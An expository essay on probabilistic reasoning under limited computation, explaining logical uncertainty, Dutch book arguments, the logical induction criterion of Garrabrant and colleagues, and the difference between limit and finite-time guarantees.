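# Long-run and finite-time standards for probabilistic reasoning with limited computation

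## Reasoning with limited computation, and two kinds of standard for it

A reasoner with limited computing time often has to assign a probability to a claim it could in principle check, such as that a very large number is prime or that a long program will print a particular output. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards for doing this. Some constrain only the reasoner's behavior as its computing time grows without limit, while others bound its error at a stated time or after a stated amount of computation.

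### Uncertainty about facts and about consequences

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output. A coin toss that she did not see may have determined the input, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not done the calculation. She has to look to learn how the coin landed, but she can find out whether the digit is even or odd by calculation alone, because the definition of pi determines it.

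Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, while uncertainty about the digit is logical, because it concerns a claim that follows from what she already knows but has not yet worked out. Calculation can be informative even though, in Claude Shannon's theory of information, a deterministic computation cannot yield more information about its data than the data already held. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) gives a sensible explanation: a mathematician who checks a special case of a conjecture is unsure about the conjecture, not the data, and the result is evidence about the conjecture.

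Formal accounts of knowledge have mostly ignored limits on computation by treating an agent who knows some facts as also knowing all their logical consequences, an idealisation called logical omniscience. Jaakko Hintikka identified the problem in 1962, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) still describes any solution as a balance between idealisation and the logical abilities of the agents in the models. Real people fall far short of logical omniscience. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1591, but they will probably get stuck if someone asks them for the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so what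 a person knows seems to depend partly on what she can compute from the question as she hears it.

### Why the laws of probability do not help

Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). Let A be "1 + 1 = 2", which should have probability 1, and let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and given the axioms, every statement implies it, including A. B must therefore have probability 1 even before anyone has calculated the digit. If B is false, it must have probability 0. Coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability and giving every theorem probability 1, therefore requires logical omniscience.

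The standard reason for keeping the laws of probability even in cases like this is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats an agent's probability for a claim as the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. An agent who gives 0.60 to "the digit is even" and 0.60 to "the digit is odd" will pay $1.20 for the pair of tickets. Exactly one of them pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own prices, that together guarantee her a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that any prices breaking the laws of probability allow a Dutch book, and the converse theorem that prices obeying the laws do not.

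Suppose the agent now prices both tickets at 0.50, so that her prices add up to 1. A bookie can still make her lose money in every possible outcome. If the digit is odd, "the digit is odd" is a theorem, and a bookie who has done the calculation can buy that ticket for 50 cents and collect $1. Garrabrant and colleagues, crediting Ellery Eells, conclude that an agent must be logically omniscient to avoid every Dutch book, because a bookie needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks.

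How much this should worry the agent depends on what "guarantee" means. If a guaranteed loss must be one that somebody could foresee from what the agent now knows, then 0.50 is safe and the argument no longer requires her to be omniscient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case where following the argument would be a mistake. The agent must post odds on a sentence that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a certain loss, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 might be right and cost her nothing. Yet the price in the middle reflects her evidence. This is a good reason to think that immunity to every Dutch book is the wrong standard for a limited reasoner.

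An obvious repair, which Ian Hacking and others have tried in various forms, is to enforce P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the agent has proved that A implies B. But this leaves open the original question of which probabilities she should have before the proof. Another repair is to weaken the axioms so that only tautologies, the truths of propositional logic, must have probability 1. A claim about a digit of pi can then have probability 0.50, but the agent must still recognise every tautology immediately, including ones with thousands of variables. Strengthening the axioms makes matters worse. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1, provable or not, then no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them.

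### Criteria and algorithms

A criterion of good inference is a test that a sequence of probabilities passes or fails. An algorithm is a procedure that produces such a sequence. Similarly, the criterion for a sorted list is that no entry is larger than the one after it, and programmers have written dozens of algorithms, fast and slow, whose output meets it.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of the earlier paper, first defines the logical induction criterion. The criterion says roughly that no quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited money from the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The paper then states, as a separate theorem, that some computable sequence of probabilities meets the criterion. This theorem matters because a criterion can be too strict for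 any algorithm to meet. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a probability distribution over logical sentences with many attractive properties, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no algorithm can even approximate it.

The distinction also matters for criticism. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, but a better algorithm might meet the same criterion. If the criterion permits some bad behaviour, though, knowing that an algorithm meets it does not rule that behaviour out, however well the program is written.

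### Limit guarantees and finite-time guarantees

Let err(n) be the reasoner's error on day n, for instance the distance between its probability for a claim and the correct value of 0 or 1. A limit guarantee has this form:

- For every e > 0 there is a day N such that err(n) < e on every day n from N onwards.

A finite-time guarantee has this one:

- On every day n, err(n) ≤ g(n), where g is a function written down in advance.

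The limit guarantee requires only that some N exist. Nobody has to identify it, and it could be day 10 or day 10^100. The guarantee would still hold if the reasoner's first million probabilities were replaced with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with a program whose output on the input 7 might be 0 or 1. A reasoner could assign 100% to both possibilities until the day it can run the program, correct itself then, and still count as coherent in the limit. Under a finite-time guarantee with g(n) = 1/√n, by contrast, the error is at most 0.1 on day 100 and at most 0.01 on day 10,000. The convergence rate is the speed at which the gap between present and limiting values shrinks.

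It matters that g is given, because any error that goes to zero has some bound that also goes to zero. For example, g(n) could be the largest error from day n onwards, but computing that g would require knowing the reasoner's whole future. A finite-time guarantee also doesn't always imply a limit guarantee, since g might level off at 0.05 and never go lower.

Sometimes the missing g cannot be computed. Consider a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 1/2 until a systematic search finds a proof or a refutation, and then switches to 1 or 0. For each provable sentence, the error eventually drops to zero. If there were a computable bound on the wait that depended only on the sentence's length, anyone could decide whether a sentence is provable by running the search for that long and, if no proof had turned up, concluding that none exists. Logicians have shown that no such decision procedure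 exists even for the truths of pure logic, so there is no such bound.

Other cases are more hopeful, because a convergence proof can contain a rate that its author never wrote out. *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (2026) develops general theorems for extracting such rates from proofs about probability. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that logical induction's good properties hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit".

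Guarantees also differ in whether a single bound covers every claim. Suppose a reasoner is working on a numbered list of claims, and its error about claim k on day n is k/(k + n).

| | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Claim 10 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Claim 100 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |

Along every row the error goes to zero. It falls below 0.1 on day 10 for claim 1, on day 91 for claim 10 and on day 901 for claim 100. But there is no day on which the error is below 0.1 for every claim, because on day n the error for claim n is still 0.5, and it is larger for later claims. The convergence is therefore non-uniform. It would be uniform if the error were at most 1/n for every claim, and every error would then be below 0.1 from day 11 onwards. The weakest guarantees are neither uniform nor explicit. This one is explicit, because anyone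 who knows k and n can work out the error, so it is a finite-time guarantee even though it is non-uniform.

### Observations and computing steps

A reasoner can run short of observations or of computing steps, and counting in days does not distinguish the two. Computing the digit of pi takes many steps but no observations. Learning from examples can be limited by observations rather than steps, at least in the best-known theorem about it.

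Aaronson presents that theorem, which belongs to the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner has a finite set H of |H| hypotheses, one of which is true. It sees m examples drawn independently at random from the same source and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. If m is at least (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from that source. The proof uses the fact that a hypothesis that is wrong more often than ε fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is below δ for the stated m.

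This is a finite guarantee with no hidden constants, and it requires surprisingly few examples. With 2^100 hypotheses, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, 1,479 examples are enough. Squaring the number of hypotheses to 2^200 raises the requirement only to 2,865. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding a hypothesis that fits, and trying all 2^100 at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

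Whether a faster search exists is a question about polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of the input's length n. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In exponential time, the number of steps grows like 2^n, so each extra digit of input doubles the work. Computer scientists use the distinction between polynomial and exponential time as a rough guide to which computations are feasible.

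If the usual assumptions of cryptography are correct, some learning problems have no polynomial-time solution even when there is plenty of data. Aaronson's argument uses pseudorandom functions. A short secret key completely determines each of these functions, but no polynomial-time algorithm can tell them apart from truly random ones. If a polynomial-time learner could predict new values of a pseudorandom function from old ones, it could be used to tell that function apart from a random one, whose values are unpredictable. So no polynomial-time learner can make these predictions, even with more examples.

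Dutch books raise the same difficulty, because it can be hard even to recognise one. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone sells one ticket on each of n clauses of the form "p and not q and r". Each ticket costs $1 and pays $(n + 1) if its clause is true. A buyer of all n tickets makes a profit if at least one clause is true, and otherwise loses $n. Her profit is therefore certain exactly when "at least one of these clauses is true" is a tautology. Nobody knows a polynomial-time test for that, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. So even if we keep only the weakest axiom, the one about tautologies, a limited reasoner can't be expected to satisfy it.

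Polynomial time has its own weakness as a measure of feasibility, because it constrains only how the work grows with the size of the input. An algorithm that takes n^10000 steps runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take about 10^60 steps, but because that number is a constant, the problem counts as easy by this measure. Aaronson replies that absurd constants are rare enough in practice that asymptotic claims deserve the benefit of the doubt. That is fair for algorithms that people have run and timed, but less convincing for a method too slow for anyone to try.

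## The logical induction criterion and what it guarantees in the limit

The best reason to set a standard that applies only in the limit, even for a reasoner who has to bet today, is that the reasoner can't be coherent today. No program can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of a language that can express arithmetic.

### Why coherence has to wait

Mercier and colleagues prove this while looking for a logic of induction that meets two of Hilary Putnam's conditions. The language should be rich enough for scientific hypotheses, which means that it should at least contain arithmetic, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally by computation. They start from a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. A model is a structure in which every sentence is either true or false. In this framework every permitted model has the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and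 so on as its domain, with the usual addition and multiplication. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 must satisfy three axioms:

- G1: P(A) = 1 if A is true in every permitted model.
- G2: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if no permitted model makes both A and B true.
- G3: P("some number has property F") is the least upper bound of the probabilities of "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)" over all n.

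G1 gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, so no program can compute P. Permitting every model of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, would limit G1 to what those axioms prove, but Mercier and colleagues show that P remains uncomputable as long as G3 stays. Take the claim that some number has property F, and suppose that the instances F(0), F(1) and so on already have probability 1 if true and 0 if false. If the claim is true, one of its instances has probability 1, so G3 gives the claim probability 1. If it is false, every finite disjunction of its instances has probability 0, and so does the claim. Repeating this step covers formulas with any number of quantifiers, so P again matches arithmetical truth. Dropping G3 while keeping the fixed domain also fails, because G1, G2 and the fixed domain together imply G3.

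So both have to go, which leaves two weaker axioms:

- D1: P(A) = 1 if Peano arithmetic proves A.
- D2: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if Peano arithmetic proves that A and B are not both true.

This is ordinary coherence, and some functions that satisfy it are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that converges to its probability. But no such function is computable. If a program could compute P to any desired precision, we could go through all the sentences in order and build a theory by adding each sentence or its negation, keeping the probability of the conjunction of everything chosen so far positive. At least one of the two choices always works, and computing P precisely enough would reveal one that does. This would give us a computable, consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and settles every sentence, which is impossible by Gödel's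 incompleteness theorem.

The argument needs arithmetic, D1 and D2. For example, giving probability 1 to every sentence is easy to compute and satisfies D1 but violates D2.

Mercier and colleagues are unhappy with limit-computable probabilities because at any finite step nobody knows how far the current guess is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low, so "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but those usually come with rates of convergence. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable function that "learns *logically*". They do not discuss logical induction, but the criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues matches their request quite well. It concerns a sequence of probability assignments, one for each day. Each day's assignment is computable and therefore incoherent somewhere, but the limit of the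 sequence is coherent.

### Markets, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices, as in the Dutch book argument, but their reasoner posts new prices every day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The criterion has four ingredients.

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is open on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. An open world can still be impossible because it contradicts a theorem that is not yet in Dₙ. For instance, some open worlds make "1 + 1 = 2" false until that sentence appears.

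A market is a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, where Pₙ gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1.

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies T₁, T₂, …. Strategy Tₙ lists finitely many sentences and specifies how many shares of each to buy on day n, with negative numbers for sales. These numbers must be continuous functions of the prices through day n, and all trades are made at that day's prices. The trader is efficiently computable if some program writes out Tₙ in time polynomial in n.

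Suppose a trader buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the holdings are worth $3 and the trader is 53 cents ahead. If it is false, they are worth $4 and the trader is $1.53 ahead. But until the deductive process reaches "1 + 1 = 2", a world in which that sentence is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true also remains open, and the trader's net worth in that world is −$6.47.

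To define exploitation, take the trader's net worth on every day n in every world that is open on day n, and collect all these values in one set:

- { W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is a day and W is a world open on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

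Without the continuity condition, the criterion would be impossible to meet. For example, a sentence can be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. If the trader's orders vary continuously with the price, it must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

Such prices could be useful wherever a reasoner has to act before it has a proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a program that can read another program's source code and must decide whether to cooperate with it. The first program may need some degree of confidence that the other will cooperate before proving anything about it.

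### "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the sentence enters the deductive process on day 10.

| Day | Spent so far | Lowest net worth in an open world | Highest net worth in an open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
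| 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

From day 10 on, every open world values every share at $1. The trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows by 50 cents a day forever, so the trader exploits the market.

If the trader in the example instead bought a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, some open world would always make all its shares worthless. Its lowest net worth would fall without limit, from −$0.50 on day 1 to −$500 on day 1,000 and beyond, so this would not count as exploitation. The trader would also fail to exploit the market if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents for a million days and was then corrected to $1, because its net worth would never exceed $500,000. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days always leaves a logical inductor.

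The criterion requires more than convergence. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 1 − 1/n dollars on day n. The price tends to $1, but a trader that buys one share a day gains 1/n dollars on day n, which adds up to about $14.39 over the first million days and grows without limit. A price of 1 − 1/n² also fails, because a trader that waits for the proof takes no risk and can buy n² shares on day n, gaining $1 every day. For any fixed power k, the price of a proved sentence must therefore stay within 1/nᵏ of $1 from some day onward, but that day is unknown.

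### What happens to the price of one sentence

For every sentence A, the price Pₙ(A) converges to a limit P∞(A) as n grows. If it kept oscillating instead, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high, which the criterion rules out.

Suppose the price of A never settles. Then there are two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that the price falls below the lower one and rises above the higher one infinitely often. A trader that buys one share below 40 cents and sells it above 60 cents makes at least 20 cents each time. This nearly completes the proof, but the trader's rule is discontinuous, since a price of 39.9 cents triggers a purchase and a price of 40.1 cents doesn't. A trader that buys whenever the price is low might also buy 10 shares and sell them, then 100, then 1,000. It would profit on every batch, but the money at risk would grow without limit, and its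 net worth would have no lower bound.

Garrabrant and colleagues fix both problems by keeping the trader's holding h between 0 and 1 share. When the price is below 45 cents, the trader buys a fraction of the 1 − h shares it lacks. This fraction rises steadily from 0% at 45 cents to 100% at 40 cents, so it is 40% at 43 cents. Similarly, the trader sells a fraction of h that rises from 0% at 55 cents to 100% at 60 cents.

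If every trade were made at 50 cents, the trader's cash would be −0.50h, where h is the number of shares it holds. It actually buys for at least 5 cents less than that price and sells for at least 5 cents more, so its cash is at least 0.05v − 0.50h, where v is the total number of shares bought and sold so far. Since h is at most 1 and the holding can't be worth less than zero, the trader's net worth is at least 0.05v − 0.50 in every world, and it can never be more than 50 cents down. Because the price keeps passing both levels, h keeps going from 0 to 1 and back, and each round trip adds 2 to v. A thousand round trips guarantee at least $99.50, and the guaranteed amount grows without bound. The trader exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion. So the price can swing between 40 and 60 cents only finitely often, though the theorem gives no bound on the number of swings.

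The limiting prices are coherent, because similar traders could exploit any incoherence. If a theorem's price settled at 97 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy one share a day, making 3 cents on each. Or suppose that A and B provably can't both be true, and that their prices settle at 30 and 20 cents while the price of "A or B" settles at 55 cents. Each day, a trader can buy one share each of A and B for a total of 50 cents and sell one share of "A or B" for 55 cents. In every open world, the shares it bought are worth exactly what it owes on the share it sold, so it keeps the 5-cent difference.

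Arbitrage works even on sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, these shares are worth at least $10 in every open world.

Non-dogmatism means that a sentence's limiting price is above 0 if the axioms don't refute it, and below 1 if they don't prove it. If the price of an unrefuted sentence did go to zero, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. After ten purchases it would own ten shares and have spent less than $1. However many shares it bought, it could never lose more than $1. But there is always an open world in which the sentence is true and every share is worth $1, so the trader's highest possible net worth would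 grow without bound.

A logical inductor's limit has an advantage over the limit-computable functions that Mercier and colleagues construct, which mix finitely many complete theories. There are infinitely many mutually exclusive sentences that are each consistent with Peano arithmetic. The logical inductor's limit gives all of them a positive probability, while a mixture of m complete theories can do so for at most m of them. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting probability of a sentence consistent with Peano arithmetic is at least C × 2^(−k), where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant whose value they don't give.

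### Sentences judged on the day they come up

Coherence in the limit is fairly easy to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 also achieves it. Even the reasoner that assigns a sentence probability 1/2 until it finds a proof or refutation gives probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences in the limit, even though it never anticipates a proof.

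A harder test uses a sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃, … and considers Pₙ(Aₙ), the probability assigned to Aₙ on day n. The sequence must be efficiently computable, meaning that a program can write down Aₙ in time polynomial in n, but finding out whether Aₙ is true can take any amount of time. Provability induction is the theorem that, for a logical inductor, Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1 if every Aₙ is provable and to 0 if every Aₙ is refutable. The reasoner who waits for proofs fails this test whenever the proofs take longer than n days. A reasoner who gives every sentence probability 1 meets the condition for provable sentences but not the one for refutable sentences.

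The proof again constructs a trader. Suppose every Aₙ is a theorem, but on infinitely many days n the price of Aₙ is below 90 cents.

1. On day n the trader writes down Aₙ and looks up its price.
2. It checks which of its earlier purchases the deductive process has already proved. A full check might take too long for a polynomial-time trader, so it gives up after n steps and treats the share as unproved for the time being. On some later day the check will finish.
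3. It has an allowance of one unproved share in total. If the price of Aₙ is below 95 cents, it spends part of what is left of this allowance, rising to all of it at 90 cents or less.
4. Its unproved shares have cost at most 95 cents. Every other share is worth $1 in every open world and cost less than that. So its net worth never falls below −$0.95.
5. Every Aₙ is a theorem, so every share eventually gets its proof, locks in a profit of at least 5 cents and frees the allowance for another purchase. Underpriced sentences keep coming, so the total profit has no bound.

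The trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't have such prices. The same argument works for refutable sentences, with the trader selling instead of buying.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the theorem to a program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no single proof covers all inputs. Let Aₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each Aₙ can be proved by running the program on input n, and each is quick to write down even if the program is very slow. Suppose the run takes so long that the deductive process proves Aₙ only on day 2ⁿ. By provability induction, there is some N such that the price of Aₙ on day n is above 99 cents for every n greater than N. If N is smaller than 10, the prices have the following leads over the deductive process.

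| Input n | Price above 99 cents by | Proof arrives on | Lead in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | day 10 | day 1,024 | 1,014 |
| 20 | day 20 | day 1,048,576 | 1,048,556 |
| 30 | day 30 | day 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,794 |

The lead keeps growing, and it would grow faster if prg were slower. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe logical inductors as outpacing deduction and learning such patterns "in a timely manner". The phrase refers only to a limit guarantee for the price of Aₙ on day n, and they note that this guarantee does not bound N. If N is a trillion, the guarantee supports nothing in the table and does not constrain the prices of the first trillion sentences.

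The trader's income shows why the theorem's proof can't give a specific day. If the trader buys a share of A₁₀ at 90 cents on day 10, it has to wait until A₁₀ is proved on day 1,024 to make 10 cents. If it then buys a share of A₁₀₂₄ at the same price, the proof arrives on day 2^1024, a number with 309 digits, and its total profit is 20 cents. The criterion forbids only unlimited profit, so this trader puts very little pressure on the market in any period people care about. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose such traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer one could exploit the same mistakes faster, but the theorem itself gives no time bound.

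The choice of day n for sentence n is harmless. If a program can write down A₁, A₂, A₃, ... in polynomial time, it can also write down every second sentence, or the sentences numbered n². Provability induction also applies to these faster sequences, so for large enough n the market prices the sentence numbered n² approximately correctly by day n. The prices along such a sequence also stay accurate, because the largest later error for the nth sentence tends to zero as n grows.

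Market prices also come to reflect relations between sentences. Although no trader can predict the output of prg(n), exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true, so the sum of their prices on day n tends to $1. If the sum were $1.10 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share of each, wait for the proof that exactly one pays out, and keep 10 cents each time.

### Frequencies and calibration

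In many sequences of sentences, no fast method can predict which are true and which are false. For example, let Aₙ be "digit number a(n) of pi is a 7", where a(n) is the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for anyone to compute that digit by day n. A sensible reasoner would give each Aₙ a probability of about 10% until it learns the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues define unpredictability relative to the market. A weighting assigns each day a weight between 0 and 1. The weights sum to infinity and may depend continuously on the prices, as a trader's orders may. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to p for every weighting that a polynomial-time program can generate. In other words, no efficient method can pick out a part of the sequence where truths are more common than elsewhere. They prove that Pₙ(Aₙ)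 then tends to p. If the price were 7 cents infinitely often and the frequency were 10%, a trader could buy at 7 cents, collect 10 cents per share on average and grow rich on the difference. A sequence of theorems has frequency 1 under every weighting, so provability induction is a special case, and the paper derives it this way. For the digits of pi, the result depends on the assumption that they are this hard to predict.

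Calibration means that if the market keeps pricing sentences at around 80 cents, about 80% of them are true. The calibration theorem covers efficiently computable sequences of decidable sentences Aₙ. If the price of Aₙ is between two values a and b on infinitely many days, the theorem constrains the running proportion of true sentences on those days. If that proportion converges, its limit is between a and b. Otherwise, it still comes arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to some value between a and b.

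The clause about non-convergence is needed because a logical inductor can have a poor record even when its probabilities are right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence that comes in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. Every sentence in a cluster is equivalent to the claim that a particular, very distant digit of pi is even, and each cluster uses a different digit. Each cluster contains more than 90% of all the sentences so far, so the running proportion of true sentences is above 90% at the end of a true cluster and below 10% at the end of a false one. If nobody can predict the digits, 50% is the right probability for every sentence, and a logical inductor's prices tend to 50 cents. But its record will look terrible most of the time, and good only when the running proportion passes through 50%.

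Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can add sentences she is sure of and assign them 80% too. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property called unbiasedness. For any weighting of the kind described above, if the weighted average difference between price and truth converges, it converges to zero. It must converge if the weighting is sparse enough for a polynomial-time program to learn whether earlier sentences were true before the next forecast is due. Neither result bounds the bias after a given number of forecasts, whereas some theorems do bound regret in this way.

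### Prices for sentences about the market

A logical inductor over arithmetic can also price sentences about its own prices, because the market is computable and arithmetic can describe it. Today's price of Aₙ approaches today's expectation of its price on a chosen later day. Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust. Roughly, today's probability of Aₙ, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, tends to be at least 95%, even if today's unconditional price is only 30 cents.

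The exact theorem replaces "above 95 cents" with a condition that takes effect gradually as the price rises past 95 cents. With a sharp cutoff, the theorem would be false for sentences like "my price on that later day will be below 50 cents". Given that the price will be 50 cents or more, this sentence is certainly false, so nobody should trust the later price. On the later day, a logical inductor's price for such a sentence is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side of 50 it will be on.

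### General claims stay uncertain

For large n, a logical inductor's price on day n for the claim "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is close to $1. In the limit, its price for every such instance is $1. But by assumption the axioms don't prove the general claim "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2", so by non-dogmatism the limiting price of this claim is below $1.

Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's probability for "for every x, F(x)" should approach 1 as it sees more and more of the instances and all of them turn out to be true. Logical inductors fail this requirement, called Gaifman inductivity. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it doesn't prove its own consistency, so the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues say that this price need not even be high.

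It is coherent to be certain of every instance of a claim but unsure of the general claim. Suppose the claim about prg has a limiting price of 70 cents, while the conjunction of its first n instances has a limiting price of $1 for every n. The remaining 30% belongs to worlds in which prg behaves well on every ordinary number but misbehaves on some "non-standard" number that comes after all of them. The axioms of Peano arithmetic can't rule out such numbers, and the deductive process never produces evidence against them.

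Garrabrant and colleagues state that no computable method can be both coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive. They credit Will Sawin and Abram Demski with a stronger result from 2013, that no program can approximate an ideal state of belief that is non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive and coherent even in a very weak sense.

Axiom G3 of Mercier and colleagues helps to explain why. It is a form of Gaifman's requirement that applies to all formulas, and it forces the probabilities to coincide with arithmetical truth. A formula of arithmetic can define the limit of any computable sequence of prices but not arithmetical truth, so prices can't converge to probabilities that satisfy G3. Gaifman inductivity is weaker, because it concerns only claims "for every x, F(x)" where a program can check each F(x). It is easy to satisfy on its own, by giving each such claim probability 1 and dropping it to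 0 if a counterexample turns up. But prices can't converge to coherent probabilities that satisfy it. If they did, a machine with access to the answers to all halting problems could compute those probabilities and use them, as in the earlier argument about D1 and D2, to build a consistent theory that contains all the true claims of this kind and settles every sentence. Gödel's argument applies to that machine too, and shows that it can't build such a theory.

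Whether the loss matters depends on what the general claim is about. Mercier and colleagues grant that if all individuals come in a single sequence, then "all swans are white" just means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. Someone who says "every number" normally means 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the 30% on non-standard worlds is doubt about something she never meant. That seems to me a real drawback of the criterion.

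The same doubt is useful, however. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a sentence B is consistent with the axioms, a logical inductor's prices conditional on B form a logical inductor for the theory with B added. A mathematician can therefore ask what would follow if B were true, even if B contradicts a general claim that is true but unprovable. The doubt also has little effect on predictions about actual computations. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent and f is any computable function, however fast it grows, then the day-n price of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic" tends to $1 as n grows.

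## What a logical inductor does at finite times

The logical induction criterion allows a logical inductor to post any prices for a billion days, as long as the bad prices eventually stop. The theorems about logical inductors therefore do not fix the price of any sentence on any particular day.

### Changing finitely many days

If two markets' prices differ on only finitely many days, either both markets are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations.

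For example, suppose we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with a table in which "0 = 1" costs $1. A trader can sell shares of "0 = 1" without risk, because a share sold for $1 can never cost the seller more than $1. By selling one share a day, the trader makes about $1 billion. By selling n shares on day n, it makes about $5 × 10^17. It can even sell 2^n shares on day n, since writing that number takes only n + 1 binary digits, and its winnings in dollars then have about 301 million digits. But after the billionth day the original prices return, and no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited money from those, so none of these traders exploits the market.

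The proof has to handle traders whose orders depend on early prices. Suppose trader T exploits one market, and a second market has the same prices from day N onwards. Running T unchanged against the second market might not work, because T could place different orders there forever. For example, T might buy, every day, as many shares of some sentence as that sentence cost in dollars on day 1, and the day 1 prices might differ. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore write the first market's prices before day N into the program of a copy of T. The copy uses these in place of the second market's early prices, so it places exactly the orders T would have placed in the first market. From day N onwards it also trades at the same prices, so its net worth differs from T's by at most a fixed amount, left over from the early days. The copy's possible gains are therefore still unlimited and its possible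 losses still limited, which means it exploits the second market.

Every finite list of prices is the beginning of some logical inductor, because we can always continue the list with the prices of another logical inductor. So nobody can tell from a finite record whether a market meets the criterion. The criterion also can't imply that a particular theorem's price is above 90 cents on day 1,000. Any finite-time guarantee must come from another source, such as the details of a particular algorithm.

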